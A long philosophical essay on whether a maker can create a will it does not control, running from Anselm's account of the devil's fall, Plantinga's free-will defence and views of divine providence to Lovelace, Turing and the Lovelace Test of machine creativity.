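Katherin Rogers, whose *Anselm on Freedom* (2008) Wood quotes, defends Anselm. She argues that the devil brought about his choice by his own conscious effort and had a reason for it, since the extra good really was good. If he had chosen to persevere, he would have had a reason for that too. Only his preference for one over the other has no earlier cause. Rogers grants that this is mysterious but adds that "mystery is not logical impossibility".

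Rogers's reply works against the crude form of the objection. A tile that falls on a man's head is bad luck because he had nothing to do with it, whereas the devil acted to get something he wanted. The reply works less well when we compare the devil with an angel who stayed loyal. God punishes one for ever and rewards the other for ever, so the difference between them ought to justify such different treatment. On Rogers's account, we can say that each angel made its own choice, but we cannot point to anything better in the loyal angel that led it to stay loyal. A libertarian can answer that the loyal choice is itself the better thing and needs nothing better to explain it. Readers of Anselm probably divide mainly over whether that answer is enough.

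Rogers faces another difficulty, which comes from Anselm's own opening. If creatures have nothing they did not receive, and the devil's choice is something, then he received it from God. She answers that God made the will and both of its desires, but that when the devil chose, one desire prevailed over the other and nothing new came into existence for God to have caused.

W. Matthews Grant, who also defends the view that a sin's defect is only an absence, takes the opposite side. He holds that God causes everything real in creation, including creatures' choices. He thinks creatures still have libertarian freedom and could have chosen otherwise. On his view, God and the creature both cause the choice, and God's causing it is not an earlier event that settles what the creature will do.

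Grant can cite Anselm's claim that creatures have nothing of their own, and Rogers can cite his claim that the devil's will was its own efficient cause. But Rogers makes the devil's contribution so slight that it hardly exists, even though God condemns the devil for it. Grant, like Aquinas, holds that God causes the whole choice, so he has to explain why God does not also cause its wrongness. His explanation relies on the theory that evil is a lack.

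Williams, in *Be Anxious for Nothing*, argues that Anselm leaves little of that theory intact. Anselm's student asks why anyone should fear evil, and how it could enslave a soul to its passions, if it is nothing. Anselm replies by distinguishing the lack of justice, which is nothing, from evils such as pain, which are something. Grant can accept that pain is something, since he needs only the wrongness of the choice to be a lack.

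All of this assumes that Anselm was a *voluntarist*, someone who thinks the will can decide between motives without the intellect's judgement settling the choice. The usual alternative is *intellectualism*, the view that the will follows the intellect's judgement of what is best. The philosopher Tomas Ekenberg thinks neither label fits. He argues that the voluntarist reading makes Anselm's account of motivation incoherent, and that Anselm's conditions for acting rightly do not fit intellectualism either.

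In the thought experiment, the angel could not will anything until God gave it something to want, which suggests why a voluntarist reading might run into trouble. If all willing comes from the will for happiness or the will for justice, it is hard to see what the angel uses to choose between them. A third will would also have to come from God and would raise the same question. A voluntarist can reply that the angel needs no third motive, because either choice acts on a motive it already has. This is consistent, but it leaves very little meaning in the claim that the angel chooses "by itself".

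### Could rebellion have made sense to the rebel?

Even if the devil was free to rebel, it remains unclear why he would want to. Wood calls this the "harder problem". If a man were offered a fortune or a fall from a high window and chose the fall, his freedom to choose wouldn't explain why he did it. Even a choice between two good things can be baffling, as when a man turns down a fortune for a piece of cake. Obeying God is supposed to be the greatest good, so whatever tempted the devil should have seemed trivial to him by comparison.

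Anselm saw part of the problem. He argues that the devil knew he would deserve punishment but did not know that God would punish him. If the devil had been certain of it, he could not have chosen as he did, because nobody who wants to be happy chooses misery. This explains how the devil could risk punishment, but not why he would prefer what he chose to obeying God.

Wood tries to show it with consumer preference theory, the part of economics that models how a shopper divides her money. A budget line shows every mix of goods she can afford. An indifference curve joins mixes she likes equally well, and a higher curve means more satisfaction. She does best where her budget line just touches the highest curve she can reach. Wood's shoppers divide their money between burgers and hot dogs, and his angels divide their attention between the gift of perseverance and the forbidden good. God sets both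 how much the angels like each good and how much attention each one takes.

Anselm holds that the two goods exclude each other, so a mixture of them needs explaining. Wood suggests that an angel can attend to both, and that we count it as choosing the forbidden good outright once that good gets most of its attention.

Wood uses graphs, but an invented formula gives the same result in numbers. Suppose an angel has 100 units of attention and can use each one to obtain one unit of either perseverance or the forbidden good. Let its satisfaction from *P* units of perseverance and *F* units of the forbidden good be √(3*P*) + √(2*F*). Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The 3 and the 2 give the angel a slight preference for perseverance, because Wood thinks a good God would have started the angels with that preference.

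| What the angel does | Perseverance | Forbidden good | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the mix that suits it best | 60 | 40 | 22.4 |
| Gives the forbidden good the larger share | 40 | 60 | 21.9 |
| Takes only the forbidden good | 0 | 100 | 14.1 |
| Obeys God's command | 75 | 12.5 | 20.0 |

Until God commands anything, the angel has no reason to move from 60 and 40. It is free to take only the forbidden good, but its satisfaction would then drop from 22.4 to 14.1. This is a small example of the harder problem of explaining why a creature would make a choice that it is free to make but has no reason to make.

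Then God forbids the good. In Wood's model, he asks the angels to act as if it took more attention than it does. Suppose they are to count each unit of the good as taking two units of attention. The best mix is then 75 units of perseverance and 12.5 of the good, since 75 + (2 × 12.5) = 100, and it gives a satisfaction of 20. But each unit of the good still takes only one unit of attention, so an angel who ignores the command can keep the old mix and get 22.4. The obedient angel has 12.5 units of attention left over, but using them on perseverance would raise its satisfaction only to 21.2. As long as the devil expects no punishment, he is right to think that disobedience will make him happier.

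On Wood's reading of Anselm, God gave the command so that the angels could become moral agents. Without it they would simply have satisfied their desires as they arose. By giving up something they wanted, they could show that they loved justice for its own sake.

Wood adds two later stages because keeping 40 units of a good that God has told you to cut down on does not sound like the fall of Satan. In the first, Satan gloats because he thinks he has thwarted God, and his taste for the forbidden good grows. If the 3 and the 2 in the formula change places, his best mix becomes 40 units of perseverance and 60 of the forbidden good, and for the first time he prefers the forbidden good outright. In the second, his preferences follow the curve economists give an addict, which bends the other way because the more he has of something, the more he wants. Satan then puts all his attention into the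 forbidden good and can no longer value perseverance at all.

### The trouble with the obedient angels

Barnwell (2016), in *The 'harder problem' of the devil's fall is still a problem*, raises several objections to Wood's model. By Wood's rule, an angel chooses the forbidden good outright only when that good gets the larger share. If the split is 60 to 40 in favor of perseverance, the devil falls while still choosing perseverance. He also falls by staying where God first put him. If that is the first sin, God seems to punish a trivial fault with eternal damnation.

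Barnwell thinks the later stages don't help the model much. If the slide from 60 and 40 to total depravity was inevitable, Satan's whole punishment still rests on the trifle that started the slide. If he could have stopped halfway, either he had already fallen by then, and the trifle was enough to damn him, or he hadn't, and the model has not explained the fall.

Barnwell's most damaging point is that the model makes the good angels irrational. It explains the devil's choice on the assumption that a rational agent always prefers more satisfaction, but the good angels chose a satisfaction of 20 when they could have had 22.4. Wood suggests that they may have expected God to punish disobedience or reward obedience. Barnwell then asks why they expected this and the devil did not. If God gave them better judgement, God is responsible for the difference, and if he didn't, the devil made an unlucky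 mistake. This is the dilemma Wood started with. A reward would also spoil the test, because an angel who expected to gain by obeying would hardly have felt tempted.

Anselm imagined an angel that had only the will for happiness, and he thought we could neither praise nor blame such a creature. An angel that always chooses whatever satisfies it most is the same creature. The good angels' choice makes sense only if justice moved them in a way that a measure of satisfaction leaves out. The model is still useful for showing what the devil stood to gain, but it cannot explain why he took it and Gabriel did not.

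### The refusal of Iblis

In the Qur'an, God orders the angels to bow down to Adam, and all of them do except Iblis. When God asks why, Iblis answers that he is better than Adam, because God made him from fire and Adam from clay (7:12). His argument depends on God having made him, and from a superior material, whereas Milton's Satan claims to have made himself.

The puzzle about a flawless angel is less acute in the Qur'an. One verse calls Iblis one of the jinn (18:50), a separate order of beings who can obey or disobey, and many Muslim commentators conclude that he was never an angel. Iblis still raises the question of responsibility when he tells God that he will lie in wait for human beings "because You led me astray" (7:16). Adam and his wife, by contrast, say after their disobedience that they have wronged themselves (7:23). An Ash'arite has to agree with Iblis that God created his refusal,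 while denying that this excuses him. A Mu'tazilite can say that Iblis is lying about whose act it was.

Before making this threat, Iblis asks God for time until the day of resurrection, and God grants it, so he tempts humanity with God's permission. Some Sufi writers, beginning with the tenth-century mystic al-Hallaj, gave him a nobler motive, saying he refused because he would bow to nobody but God. That would make him like the daughter who refuses to sign the ruinous contract, except that God, unlike her mother, could not have been badly advised.

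## Can a maker create a will it does not control?

God gave Anselm's angel the two wants it chose between, its mind, and the situation in which it chose, so it is hard to see what the angel itself could add to the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, Dorobantu (2022) asks how anyone could create a free being while being responsible for "every ingredient, instruction, and process that goes into it". He suggests that engineers trying to build a robot with a will of its own might glimpse God's dilemma, because they would want the robot to be both pre-programmed and free.

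A maker might be unable to create an independent will, since anything it created would be the maker's own work. Or it might succeed and then have no way to ensure what the will chooses.

### Dependent and independent at once

The German philosopher F. W. J. Schelling took up the first difficulty in his 1809 essay on human freedom. He aimed it partly at Spinoza, who had identified God with Nature. According to Epoché Magazine (2024), Schelling came to see Spinoza's system as a fatalism that fixes what every agent wills. He wanted to keep the idea that everything depends on God but drop the fatalism.

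Schelling argued that when we call one thing dependent on another, we say only that it exists through the other, not what it is. A son exists through his father but is a man in his own right. An eye can exist only in a living body, yet it has something of a life of its own, since it can fall ill. Schelling even thought that dependence requires some independence, because if the dependent thing were nothing in itself, there would be nothing to depend on the other.

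This shows that having a maker does not by itself rule out having a will of one's own. But a clock also owes its existence to a maker, who decides the shape of every wheel. Aquinas would add that creatures get their natures from God along with their existence. So Schelling needed a further reason to think that human beings are not like clocks. He argued that God reveals himself in what he creates, and that only free beings are enough like God to reveal him. He also held that each person's basic character is that person's own deed, done outside time. He thought this explained why people can feel that they have always been the way they are and still blame themselves for it. Few readers have found a choice outside time easy to believe, but without something like it, the maker seems to supply the character from which the creature chooses.

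The first half of the argument is the useful one for a finite maker. The mother with the printing firm cannot claim to control her daughter's will merely because she gave birth to her. She would have to show how the upbringing determined each decision. Likewise, we cannot infer how much of a machine's conduct a company determined from the fact that the company built it.

Schelling considered an easier answer, that God holds back some of his power to leave room for human action. He rejected it because, like Aquinas, he thought no creature could survive if God did this. He held instead that people act freely within God's life.

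The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who heard Schelling lecture in Berlin in 1841, thought that God could withdraw from his creatures while still sustaining them. Frawley's *The Doctrine of Creatio Ex Nihilo in the Thought of Søren Kierkegaard* shows that Kierkegaard fully accepted the doctrine of conservation. But in an 1846 journal entry, Kierkegaard argued that only an omnipotent being can make another being independent. He admitted that this sounds strange, since we would expect unlimited power to make others completely dependent.

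Kierkegaard's argument starts from how people help each other. The more power one person has over another, the more the second person's choices depend on the first, even when the first uses that power kindly. A man who lifts his friend out of poverty cannot help him without also gaining a benefactor's standing in his life. Kierkegaard wrote that the one who has power "is himself captive in having it", and so always stands in a wrong relationship to the person he wants to free. He thought omnipotence was different because God gains nothing by giving. God can give a creature everything and, in the same act, take himself back so completely that the creature stands by itself.

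Kierkegaard's argument depends on creation out of nothing. If human beings had any existence that God had not given them, he thought, God would be one power dealing with another, and God's help would bind them as human help does. He also held that God loses no power by making someone free, and that a being that had to give up power to free another could not really free it.

What can "withdraw" mean if God never stops holding the creature in existence? Frawley explains that for Kierkegaard God is not one cause among others, so God's causing does not compete with the creature's choosing. This is close to Aquinas's view that God and the fire can both wholly produce the heat, and it has the same weakness. It rules out competition between God and the creature, but we can't see how the two act together. Kierkegaard himself called the creation of an independent being incomprehensible.

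He did insist that the independence is real, and he attacked the German Romantic philosopher Solger for losing it. He wrote that one can abolish any conflict between God and human beings either by letting the human race create God or by letting man "disappear in God". He thought Solger had done the second, because on Solger's view finite things are nothing, and so are their moral struggles. One could make the same charge against Schelling, whose free creatures act within God's own life.

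Kierkegaard's argument about benefactors is most convincing when "independent" means free of debt and influence. The mother might give her daughter the firm and promise never to interfere, but the daughter would still know where it came from. Whether she kept it or sold it, she would be responding to her mother's gift. If "independent" only means outside the maker's control, however, finite makers often produce independent beings, usually by accident, because they misjudge what they have made or grow old and die. Kierkegaard could reply that a daughter who escapes because her mother is weak was not freed by her mother, and that no finite maker can free what it makes.

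Kierkegaard also thought God's gift of an independent will was frightening. In his reading of Genesis, God's command about the forbidden tree makes Adam and Eve aware that they can obey or disobey. They find both possibilities attractive and repellent, and he compares their anxiety to the dizziness of someone looking into an abyss. Frawley argues that, for Kierkegaard, each choice repeats God's creation from nothing on a small scale, because it makes actual what was only possible. On this account, choosing reminds us that we might not have existed. We dislike the reminder and trust our own wills when we ought to yield them to God. The maker's purpose in creating an independent will was therefore for it to obey freely, which it can fail to do.

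### What Kant thought nobody could explain

Immanuel Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that nobody can understand how a free being could have a maker. He first argues that we cannot conceive of how parents produce a free being through a physical process. In a footnote, he extends this to God. If God created us, his first act would seem to fix everything we later do as part of a chain of natural causes, and then we would not be free.

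Kant believed that we know we are free because we find ourselves under moral commands, which would make no sense if we could not obey them. The most theory can do, he thought, is show that a created free being is not a contradiction. The contradiction appears only if we assume that the cause comes before its effect in time. We cannot control the past when we act, so if a past cause fixed the act, we could not control the act either. But on Kant's view time belongs to things as they appear to us, so God's act of creation and the free self as it is in itself are both outside time.

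Kant argued in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if people existed only in time, a human being would be an automaton wound up by the supreme craftsman. He compared it to the automata of Vaucanson, the French inventor who built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. The human automaton might be conscious and believe it was acting freely, but that belief would be false.

Leaving time out of the account removes the contradiction as Kant stated it, but a timeless maker might determine everything about a timeless self just as fully. Kant could answer that he promised only to block a proof that the creature can't be free, not to explain how it is free.

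On Kant's view, a finite maker could not tell from a robot's mechanism or behaviour whether it was free. Suppose an engineer knows every part of the robot and can trace each movement to an earlier state of the machine. Kant would not accept this as proof that the robot lacks freedom, because a physiologist with enough knowledge could do the same with the engineer. But no test of the robot's behaviour would show that it was free either, because Kant's evidence for freedom is the awareness of duty, which each of us has directly only in our own case. He told parents to treat a child as a free person whom they had brought into the world without its consent, not as a thing they had manufactured. From this he derived a duty to make the child happy with its lot. Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, reads this duty as an ad hoc attempt at compensation.

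### The paper-knife and Orestes

In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre discusses purpose using the example of a paper-knife. No craftsman would make one without first knowing what it is and what it is for, so its *essence*, the description of what it is and does, comes before its existence.

Sartre says that people who believe in a creator usually think of God as a superior craftsman, so that each human being carries out an idea in God's mind. Eighteenth-century philosophers gave up God but kept the idea of a shared human nature, which Sartre considers inconsistent. He argues that if nobody designed us, existence comes before essence, meaning that we exist first and only then make something of ourselves through our choices.

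Sartre also said in the lecture that even if God existed, it would change nothing. Without that claim, his argument seems to help only creatures without a maker and to concede the case for all the others. A daughter whose mother planned her as an heir seems to have been made for a purpose, like a paper-knife, and so does a robot. Sartre had dramatised his claim about God two years earlier in *The Flies*, his version of the Greek story of Orestes, who kills his mother and her lover to avenge his father. In the play, the god Jupiter keeps Argos quiet by keeping its people sorry for the father's murder, but Orestes refuses to be sorry for anything. When Jupiter demands to know who made him, Orestes answers that Jupiter did, but mistakenly made him free. Jupiter protests that he gave Orestes freedom so that Orestes would serve him. Orestes replies that this may be so, but the freedom has turned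 against Jupiter and neither of them can do anything about it.

Jupiter had a purpose for Orestes as definite as the craftsman's purpose for the knife, but Orestes, unlike the knife, can consider that purpose and refuse it. He will serve Jupiter only if he decides to, and Jupiter hoped not to need that decision. Aquinas would point out that Jupiter is a weak god, who neither sustains Orestes nor governs everything around him. A stronger god could turn the murder to some good use or kill Orestes. But he would still not have the free man's service that Jupiter asked for unless he could bring about the man's free consent.

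In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre also argued against the stronger god, who creates things afresh at every moment. If the creature has no standing of its own, he argued, it never leaves God's mind, and God has not created anything. If it does have standing of its own, it supports itself and no longer depends on its maker. Schelling had used nearly the same premise, that a dependent thing must be something in itself, to show that dependence and independence go together, whereas Sartre assumed that they exclude each other. Believers in conservation will say that Sartre has left out the possibility they defend, that a thing can be real and still depend on God for its existence.

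The lesson for finite makers is narrower than Sartre's slogans suggest. A maker's decision about what a thing is for settles what a paper-knife is, but not what a creature is if it can understand that purpose and ask whether to adopt it. Sartre assumes that Orestes is such a creature, and nothing in the play would help an engineer find out whether a particular machine was more like Orestes or the knife.

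### Could free creatures always choose well?

If God can create free wills, Jupiter's complaint raises the further question of whether a cleverer god could have made Orestes free and still had his service.

Theists often say that God allows evil because he wanted free creatures, and free creatures sometimes do wrong. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected this defence in his article *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955). He argued that if a person can freely choose well on one occasion, there is no contradiction in that person freely choosing well on every occasion. God could therefore have made free people who never sin, and did not have to choose between well-behaved robots and free people who sometimes do. Mackie concluded that a good and omnipotent God would have made people who always freely choose well.

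Some theists answer that a choice is not free if God arranges what the person chooses. Mackie replied that if freedom means that a person's character does not settle his choices, then free choices seem random, and he could not see why random choices would be valuable enough to justify the evil that comes with them.

Mackie found a paradox in asking whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot control. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it has made them, and if it can't, it was never omnipotent. He compared this to asking whether a parliament with unlimited power can pass a law that limits its own future power. He resolved the paradox by separating two kinds of omnipotence, an unlimited power to act and an unlimited power to decide what powers other things will have. God could use the second to give creatures independent powers, but he would then have given up the first.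 Kierkegaard denied this, holding that a God who lost any power by freeing us could not free us. Mackie would presumably have answered that if God still controls everything, we are not independent of him.

### Curley's bribe

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known reply to Mackie in *The Nature of Necessity* and *God, Freedom, and Evil*, both published in 1974. He agreed with Mackie that there are *possible worlds* (complete ways things could have gone) in which everyone is free and nobody ever does wrong. But he denied that God could have made any such world actual just by choosing to.

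He assumes libertarian freedom. God can put a person in a situation and leave them free, but what they then do is up to them.

Plantinga's example is Curley, a mayor of Boston who has opposed a new road. The director of highways offers him a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition, and Curley takes it. The director later wonders whether Curley would have settled for $20,000. Plantinga thinks there is an answer. Either Curley would freely have taken the smaller bribe, or he would freely have refused it. Philosophers call such claims *counterfactuals of freedom*. God knows which one is true but cannot make it true, because then he would be deciding what Curley does.

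In a simplified version, God can have Curley offered either $20,000 or $35,000, and Curley can accept or refuse either offer, which makes four possible worlds. But for each offer there is only one thing Curley would do, so God can bring about only two of the four. If Curley would accept either offer, God cannot bring about the worlds in which he freely refuses, even though they are possible. God could prevent the corruption by keeping bribes away from Curley or by making him refuse, but in neither case would Curley freely turn down the money.

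God might put Curley in a different life, so Plantinga supposes that Curley has a more general defect, which he calls *transworld depravity*. Whatever life God gave him, Curley would make at least one wrong choice if he were left free to do right or wrong. He might take a bribe in one life and break a promise in another. God could step in to prevent the wrong choice, but then Curley would not be free at that moment.

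The last step of Plantinga's argument addresses the objection that God could have created somebody else. Plantinga suggests that, for all we know, every person God could have created suffers from transworld depravity. If so, God could not have created a world with free creatures and moral goodness but no moral evil. Plantinga doesn't claim that this is true. He only needs to describe one possible situation in which God and evil both exist, because he is answering Mackie's claim that the two contradict each other.

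Richard Otte showed in 2009 that Plantinga's definition of transworld depravity was faulty, because as worded it makes it impossible for everyone to have the defect. Under the original wording, we take a perfect life, remove a single choice, and hold the rest of that world fixed, including what happens later. But later events can depend on the choice. Suppose that in one perfect life Curley refuses a bribe and a friend then freely thanks him for refusing. We cannot keep the thanks and leave open whether he refused. If something like this follows every good choice in a life, the definition's test applies to none of them. The natural repair is to hold fixed only what has happened up to the moment of choice and then ask what Curley would do. Plantinga accepted that his definition needed correcting, but the main line of his defence survives, because it requires only that, whichever perfect world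 God tried to set up, somebody would spoil it.

Whether that is possible is less certain. There may be infinitely many people God could have made, and it would be remarkable if every one of them had the flaw. Plantinga can reply that remarkable things are still possible. Daniel Howard-Snyder and John O'Leary-Hawthorne argued in 1998 that we have no more reason to believe that universal depravity is possible than to believe that, necessarily, some possible person would never go wrong. These claims contradict each other, so they think we should not claim to know either. Mackie raised a different objection in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982): he could not see how, before any creature existed, there could be contingent facts about creatures that an omnipotent God had to accept.

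God did not make the facts about Curley and can only work around them, roughly as Plato's Craftsman has to work around the limits of his materials. Plantinga thinks these facts do not threaten omnipotence, because making someone freely do something is a contradiction. Mackie thinks an omnipotent being should not have such facts to work around.

### How much God controls

Plantinga's argument depends on God's knowing what free creatures would do, and theists disagree about whether God knows this. They hold four main views about how God governs free creatures, which are easier to compare using the example of Curley's bribe.

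| View | What God knows about Curley's answer | What God decides | Could Curley's answer be one that God did not want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theological determinism | Everything, because God decided it | The offer and the answer | No, if we take account of God's whole plan |
| Molinism | What Curley would freely say to any offer | Whether Curley exists and which offers he gets | Yes, but God chose to allow it, knowing what he would say |
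| Simple foreknowledge | What Curley will say to the offer he actually gets | Whether to create Curley and leave him free | Yes, though it never surprises God |
| Open theism | What Curley might say, and how likely it is | Whether to create Curley, leave him free, and respond | Yes, and God takes a real risk |

Theological determinists, among them Jonathan Edwards, hold that God determines every choice. The standing objection is that this makes God the author of sin and leaves nobody else free. As compatibilists, they reply that Curley takes the money freely, because he wants it, even though God settled long ago what he would want. They also say that God does not share Curley's guilt, because God has a different reason for the same event. In Genesis, Joseph tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that they meant it for evil but God meant it for good.

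If compatibilists are right that control and freedom do not conflict, a will can be free even if its maker controls it, so it matters much less whether a maker can create a will it does not control. Critics doubt that such a will is really free, and often compare God to a manipulator who plants desires in his victims. Even if the critics are wrong, a compatibilist theist who grants Mackie's claim that God could have made people who always freely choose well cannot explain evil by saying that freedom required God to allow it. He has to find some other good that requires evil, such as the display of mercy and justice, and explain why that good was worth having.

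Molinism is named after Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit who published it in 1588. According to Molina, God knows what every possible creature would freely do in every possible situation. This is *middle knowledge*, which comes between God's knowledge of what is possible and his knowledge of what he has decided to create. God can plan history in detail without causing anyone's choices, by choosing whom to create and what situations to put them in. But the truths about what creatures would freely do limit which histories he can bring about. Plantinga's defence uses the same truths to explain why God might not get everything he wants.

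The main objection is that nothing seems to make these truths true. Robert Adams, an American philosopher, raised it in 1977 with a story from the First Book of Samuel. David is hiding in the town of Keilah and asks God whether King Saul will come for him, and whether the townsmen will hand him over. God says yes to both. David leaves, Saul stays at home, and the townsmen never have to decide. Molinists take this to show that God knew what the townsmen would have done. Adams asked what could make it true that they would have handed David over. It can't be their choice, because they never made it, and it can't be their characters, because if they were free, their characters did not determine what they would do. Plantinga answered that he is more confident that some such claims are true than that every truth needs something of this sort to make it true. People do say with confidence what a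 friend would have done, though an opponent can take them to mean only what he would probably have done.

Even if Molina was right, some theists dislike the God he describes. Davenport (2024), in *Kierkegaard, Hough, and the Problem of Evil*, rules out any explanation of evil that implies "a divine fine-tailoring of evils". He discusses the tortured children Ivan describes in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who seem to gain nothing in proportion to their suffering and look like sacrifices to a larger plan. A Molinist God knows what each torturer would do before putting a child within the torturer's reach. The Molinist can answer that God did not want the cruelty and that every alternative may have been worse. This may be true, but Davenport also argues that an answer to the problem of evil has to be able to console people who suffer, and it is hard to imagine telling a parent that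 God foresaw the crime and chose this arrangement anyway.

On the simple foreknowledge view, God sees the actual future but does not use truths about what creatures would have done. An old objection is that if God knew a thousand years ago that Curley would accept the bribe, Curley cannot refuse it now. The usual reply is that God's knowledge depends on the choice and not the other way round, just as a spectator knows that a man is sitting because the man is sitting. The American philosopher William Hasker has pressed a newer objection, that such knowledge would not help God govern the world. Once God sees that Curley will take the bribe, it is too late to prevent it, because what he sees is what happens. David Hunt and others have replied that God could still use what he sees to arrange other things. Knowing that Curley will accept tonight, he might arrange for an honest auditor to arrive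 next week, as long as the auditor's arrival does not affect what Curley does tonight. God could then arrange in advance to repair the damage, but he could not use his foreknowledge of the bribe to stop it.

Open theists, including Hasker, believe that there is not yet any fact about what Curley will freely do. In their view, God knows everything there is to know, including every possibility and its likelihood, but this does not include a free choice that nobody has made. In *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), the philosopher William James compared God to a chess master playing a beginner. The master does not know which move the beginner will make, but he knows every possible move and has an answer to each, so he is certain to win.

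Critics say that the God of open theism gambles with people's lives and could not have made some of the predictions in the Bible. In the Gospels, for example, Jesus correctly predicts that Peter will deny him three times before the cock crows. Open theists answer that some predictions are conditional and that others, perhaps including this one, rest on a thorough knowledge of someone's character. They accept the charge of risk. Parents also take a risk when they have children, and we do not usually think it wrong of them. James's comparison with a chess master has a limit here, since a master can win after losing half his pieces, but the loss of a person matters in a way that the loss of a pawn does not. A God who is certain of the final result may still be unable to promise anything to a particular person along the way.

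Davenport concludes that an approach in Kierkegaard's spirit should start from free will and from what is possible in a universe governed by laws. A God who leaves his creatures free and keeps nature regular cannot fit each misfortune to the person who suffers it.

A finite maker can foresee less than God can on any of the four views. Even the open theist's God knows all of Curley's possible answers and how likely each one is. The mother does not know what offers her daughter will receive, and she may never have thought of the answer her daughter gives.

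### Was there an easier way to make minds?

Plantinga's defence is mainly about the wrong that people do. It does not directly explain why animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before people existed. Some theologians explain that suffering with the "only way" argument, that evolution, with all its pain, was the only way for God to produce creatures as intelligent as we are.

Dorobantu describes how artificial intelligence could undermine this argument. If programmers can produce intelligent, sentient beings, God could presumably have done the same and spared the animals. John Puddefoot, a mathematician whose 1996 book Dorobantu discusses, inferred instead that because God did not take the easier route, suffering must be valuable in itself and necessary for minds to flourish. In his view, to become intelligent as humans are, a machine would have to grow, feel pain, know that it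 was finite, and be "condemned one day to die".

Puddefoot's inference assumes that God had a good reason for choosing evolution, which is what the sceptic doubts. Puddefoot would be wrong if someone built a mind like ours that had never suffered, but nobody would know how to check whether they had. As Dorobantu points out, the tests we can think of for machines, including Turing's, measure competence and outward behaviour, so they could not show whether an intelligent robot felt anything. Puddefoot even suggested that God had the same difficulty with us, and became human in Christ partly because there was no other way to know what being human is like. This is hard to reconcile with a God who knows everything.

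A thinking machine would also be weaker evidence than it seems that minds can arise in a world without evolution. Its programmers are products of evolution, so it would show only that evolved minds can build other minds without repeating that process. This objection has less force when the maker is an omnipotent God, who would not need animals to learn from.

Such a machine would also leave open whether God could have made free creatures with less suffering. The "only way" argument concerns intelligence and feeling, and a robot might have both even if its makers had determined everything it would ever want. A compatibilist could call the robot free if it responded to reasons, but a libertarian would say that its programmers had not yet given it a will of its own.

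## Are goals that come from a maker the creature's own?

If programmers had determined everything a robot would ever want, we might say that it had no goals of its own and merely carried out theirs. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, made an early claim of this kind in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage had designed this mechanical computer to take its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

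She did not deny that the engine could produce new results. In another note she suggested that people might invent rules for a series of numbers, set the engine to work on them, and get figures they would not otherwise have thought of. But people would still choose the rules and order the engine to follow them.

Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from something they were taught. This doesn't show that machines originate anything, but it does show that if a goal can't be mine because somebody else gave me the start of it, very few people have goals of their own.

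Some critics restate Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. This is a good reply about surprise, but it doesn't show that a machine has ideas of its own, since even a cash register can surprise a customer who has added up his bill carelessly.

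Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards that make it more likely to repeat what it has just done and punishments that make it less likely. The teacher could also give it orders. If the machine has stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher tells it to do its homework, the order becomes one of its established facts, and the machine is built so that it then starts the homework. Turing thought such a machine could work out some of its rules for itself. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

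Lovelace assumes that we know how to order the result, but Turing's teacher gets results without knowing how the machine produces them. The teacher still chooses what to reward, though. His ignorance of the mechanism doesn't by itself make the machine's goals its own, just as the ignorance of brains of the mother with the printing firm didn't make her daughter independent.

Turing also considered a theological objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to animals or machines. He rejected this but tried to answer it in its own terms. An omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. Engineers would then not be usurping God's power any more than parents do, but providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". On this view the engineer is like the human father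 in Aquinas, who prepares the matter but does not cause human nature as such. The machine's will might then owe more to God than to the company that built it. Turing called his answer mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not much impress him.

### A test the maker sets

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci complained that Turing's game encourages programmers to build machines that trick people. They proposed a stricter test, whose conditions Riedl gives in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). The machine must produce some output by a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware faults. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced it.

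Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could, with enough time, explain what it did. If the machine had learned from data, its builder could work out which data would lead to that output.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers of a large neural network can describe how training adjusted its internal numbers, but they usually can't say why those numbers produced one sentence rather than another. No machine passes if the general description counts as an explanation, but if the designers must trace the particular output, many machines pass just because they are complicated.

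Selmer Bringsjord saw the second difficulty. In an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he imagined his opponents saying that their systems are black boxes and therefore meet his condition. He answered that people already understand the tasks these systems perform. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move that astonished experts, but Go has simple rules, and we know that a procedure for playing it perfectly exists even if nobody could carry it out. Bringsjord would take notice if a machine wrote a good novel, once he had checked that it had no stored passages to draw on. Language models have since made fiction easy to generate, so the check is now the harder part, because the models have learned from an enormous number of other people's books.

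Bringsjord's answer adds to the original conditions a requirement that we have no procedure for the task. A later article by Mind Matters (2025), an outlet that argues for human exceptionalism, instead loosens the test, so that a machine passes if it produces something its programmer did not intend or foresee. A chess program passes this looser test whenever it finds a move its programmer would have missed.

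None of these versions of the test settles whose goals a machine has, because the result depends on how much the designer knows. A machine that fails could later pass without changing at all, if its designer lost his notes and forgot his methods. And if God designed us and understands everything about us, every human novelist fails, but that is a poor reason to deny that *Middlemarch* was George Eliot's own work.

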